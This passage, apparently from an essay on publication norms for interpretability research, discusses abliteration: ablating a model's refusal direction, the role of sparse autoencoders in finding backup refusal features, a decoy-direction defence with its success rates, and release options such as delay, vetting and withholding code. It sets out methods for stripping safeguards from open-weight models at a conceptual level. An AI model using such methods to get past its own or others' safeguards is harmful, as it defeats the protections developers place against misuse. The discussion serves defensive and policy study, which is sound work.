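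#### Models with stronger defences

Autoencoders might become more useful to attackers if developers protect their models against ablation. The defence in *INSEP*, for example, is meant to make ablating the usual refusal direction ineffective. An autoencoder's catalogue of features might then help an attacker find whatever else supports refusal, including any backup features.

It is not clear how well this would work, because steering with autoencoder features weakened refusal in Llama 3.1 8B only about as much as steering in random directions. A defence also changes the model's activations, so autoencoders trained on the original model may describe the protected one less accurately.

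Autoencoders trained on a base model may still be accurate enough for attackers to use on the chat version. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on the chat version. When they replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, its predictions got only a little worse, and autoencoders trained on the chat version did only slightly better. A more direct comparison of the activations was less favorable to the base-model autoencoders. Still, a developer that withheld only the autoencoders for its chat model would probably not hinder attackers much.

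A developer could measure the risk before publishing autoencoders for a protected model. Testers would attack the model with and without them, and the developer would compare how much time and computing power each attack took. If the autoencoders made no difference, there would be little reason to withhold them.

### The case for restraint

The debate about publishing interpretability research began before abliteration and was mostly about a different danger. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether this research might speed up the development of powerful AI more than it helped make AI safe. They knew of two papers on improving models that had cited Anthropic's interpretability work as a core motivation.

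They concluded that the answer depends on the work. If a result could make AI much more capable, they would have researchers share it with a few trusted people first. They would publish low-risk results widely. They also told newcomers not to worry too much, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

Some of Hobbhahn and Chan's reasons apply to refusal as well. Researchers can't reliably remove something from the internet once they have published it. Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a small number of publications to have most of the impact. If five minor papers cause no harm, that is little evidence about whether a major one will.

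If researchers publish all their methods for detecting deception, developers may train models to pass those tests without making the models honest. Attackers can also try requests on a published detector of harmful requests until they find some that it misses.

Hobbhahn and Chan included comments from other researchers. Stephen Casper, who later worked on safeguards for open-weight models, thought it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish. Nanda, who co-wrote the refusal paper the following year, also thought that most research that could directly cause harm if published was not worth doing. But he opposed secrecy because he considered it crucial for researchers to get better at understanding models.

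#### Replies to Hobbhahn and Chan

Readers disagreed about whether anyone could separate safe findings from dangerous ones. One argued that researchers who understood a network well enough to make it safe would also know how to make it more capable. He or she compared this to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into knowledge for reactors and knowledge for bombs. On this view, interpretability research had been harmless only because it had not yet explained much.

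Others thought secrecy would do more damage than publishing. One reader pointed out that far more people work on making AI capable than on interpretability, so publishing should help interpretability more. Another quoted the writer 1a3orn, who compared interpretability tools to early cars, which improved through thousands of small changes. Few people can make such changes to a tool that its creators keep private. 1a3orn would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

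Several researchers had credited interpretability with helping them improve models, but a commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about a model design called H3, knew of no real advance that had come from it, and none that had lasted as models grew. The commenter still would not publish everything, because a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

#### How the argument applies to refusal

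The harmful use of research on refusal is easier to predict. Hobbhahn and Chan had to guess whether an insight might one day help someone build a stronger model, whereas an attacker could use ablation as soon as the paper describing it was published. It is also easier to put an upper limit on the added harm in advance, since people could already remove refusal cheaply by fine-tuning.

Withholding the paper by Arditi and colleagues would probably only have delayed abliteration. The paper drew on published techniques that other researchers had already used to study concepts such as truth, humour and sentiment, and someone else could have tried them on refusal. Nobody knows how long that would have taken, and even a short delay might have mattered if it had discouraged people from building easy-to-use tools for removing safeguards.

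Arditi and colleagues hoped their findings would contribute to the discussion of responsible release. Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi told the news site Transformer in November 2026 that he felt "a bit torn". The article was about whether Hugging Face should host modified models, so the remark does not show that he regrets publishing the research.

### The case for openness

Outsiders need access to interpretability methods to audit a model's internals. Someone who read only the *Breaking Bad* audit might have concluded that gpt-oss-120b was safe from steering. Siu and colleagues could correct that impression because the model's weights and the method were both public. Agarwal and colleagues warn that openness also carries a risk, because steering is useful to attackers as well as auditors.

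A company that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor activations for signs of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues' detector, for example, identified persuasion-based jailbreaks far more accurately than a separate safety model did. Monitoring mainly benefits companies that host models, whereas ablation mainly harms the safety of open-weight models.

#### Fewer needless refusals

Understanding refusal might also help developers stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as those from security teams. The refusal direction alone is too crude for this. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, needless refusals fell towards zero, but the model also stopped refusing many requests that it should have refused.

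A developer therefore needs a way to change one kind of refusal without changing the other. The finding that models represent harm and refusal separately may help, because a developer could try to make refusal depend more closely on the model's representation of harm. Researchers would find it very hard to develop and check such methods if each group kept its findings private.

#### A defence with a decoy

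The same research has also produced defences against ablation. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) describes one called Decoy Direction Optimization, which edits the weights of a finished model. Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University developed it. The name suggests that it leads attackers to find and remove a false direction.

In Llama 3, the defence reduced the success rate of standard ablation from 85% to 1.8%. The rate stayed below 10% across six model families. The defence was less effective against an automated tool for removing refusal, which still got answers to 18% of requests, down from 88.7%.

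The researchers report that setting up the defence takes 30 to 450 times less computing than defences that require training, so even a small developer could probably use it. However, protecting a model against ablation does little to preserve its safeguards if people can still fine-tune it cheaply.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers relied on knowing how ablation works, and they used a published removal tool to find where their defence was weaker. Without public attacks, they would have had to invent their own, and their results would have been harder for others to compare.

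Publication does not help attackers and defenders equally, though. An attack that works on an existing model works on every copy people have already downloaded, but a developer can add a new defence only to future models or to corrected versions that users may ignore.

### Ways to limit publication

Researchers can choose something between secrecy and full publication:

| Option | What attackers get | What it costs defenders |
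|---|---|---|
| Open release | Everything, immediately | No access is lost |
| Delayed release | Everything, after a wait | Outside researchers wait too |
| Access for vetted researchers | Whatever leaks or other people rediscover | Fewer people find errors, and newcomers may not qualify |
| Results without code | Enough for some skilled people to rebuild the method | Others have to rebuild it to check the results |

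#### Delayed release

Delaying publication is most useful if developers hear about the finding first. Suppose they need six months to build a defence against a new attack. If researchers publish immediately, attackers can use the attack for six months before protected models appear. The defence may be ready in time if researchers instead warn developers privately and publish six months later.

If the researchers tell nobody and an attacker discovers the same method a year later, developers will still need six months to respond once they learn of it, so secrecy would have delayed the dangerous period without shortening it.

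Private warnings are common in computer security, where they let a company fix its software before a flaw becomes public. They are less effective for open-weight models already in use, but could protect the next generation, which will probably be more capable and so more dangerous without safeguards.

Google DeepMind already gives some people early access to its autoencoders. In 2024 it thanked these testers for their feedback, and it could also ask them to look for ways to misuse the tools. Autoencoders for a small model with few dangerous abilities need little checking, but a developer should be more careful with those for a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

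#### Vetted access

Nate Soares, another researcher who commented for Hobbhahn and Chan, would ideally have a large community whose members shared their findings freely with each other but not with outsiders, and promised not to use the research to make AI more capable. He admitted that creating such a community would take "magic coordination powers".

Vetting works best for a closed model, whose activations outsiders cannot study. Anyone with enough computing power can train and publish autoencoders for an open-weight model, as the independent set for Llama shows. If Google had given its Gemma autoencoders only to approved researchers, somebody else might have made a public set, though perhaps a smaller or less accurate one.

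The developer would also have to decide whom to approve. A university researcher is easier to vet than an independent one, but independent researchers also find flaws. Arditi, for example, had no institutional affiliation when he published the refusal paper.

#### Results without code

Arditi and colleagues published their code. Withholding the code would have made little difference to a skilled programmer, because the method is simple and the paper explains it. It might have slowed down less skilled people, at least until someone else wrote a tool for them.

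Withholding code is more effective when a method is complicated and depends on details the paper can leave out. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, describing its modifications only in outline. But other researchers may then be unable to tell whether a surprising result is real. They can still check part of it if the original researchers publish the test questions, scoring method and success rates.

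#### Software made to remove refusal

Holding back software that removes safeguards would hinder defenders less than holding back other interpretability tools or findings. Defenders could test their models with a privately shared tool, and most of what researchers have learned about refusal does not depend on making safeguards easy for everyone to remove.

But programmers who write software for removing safeguards may not want to hold it back. The developer of one popular tool told NPR that a few companies decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". The developer is also working to keep the tool available even if hosting sites remove abliterated models. An agreement among researchers to stop publishing removal software would not bind people who think publishing it is right.
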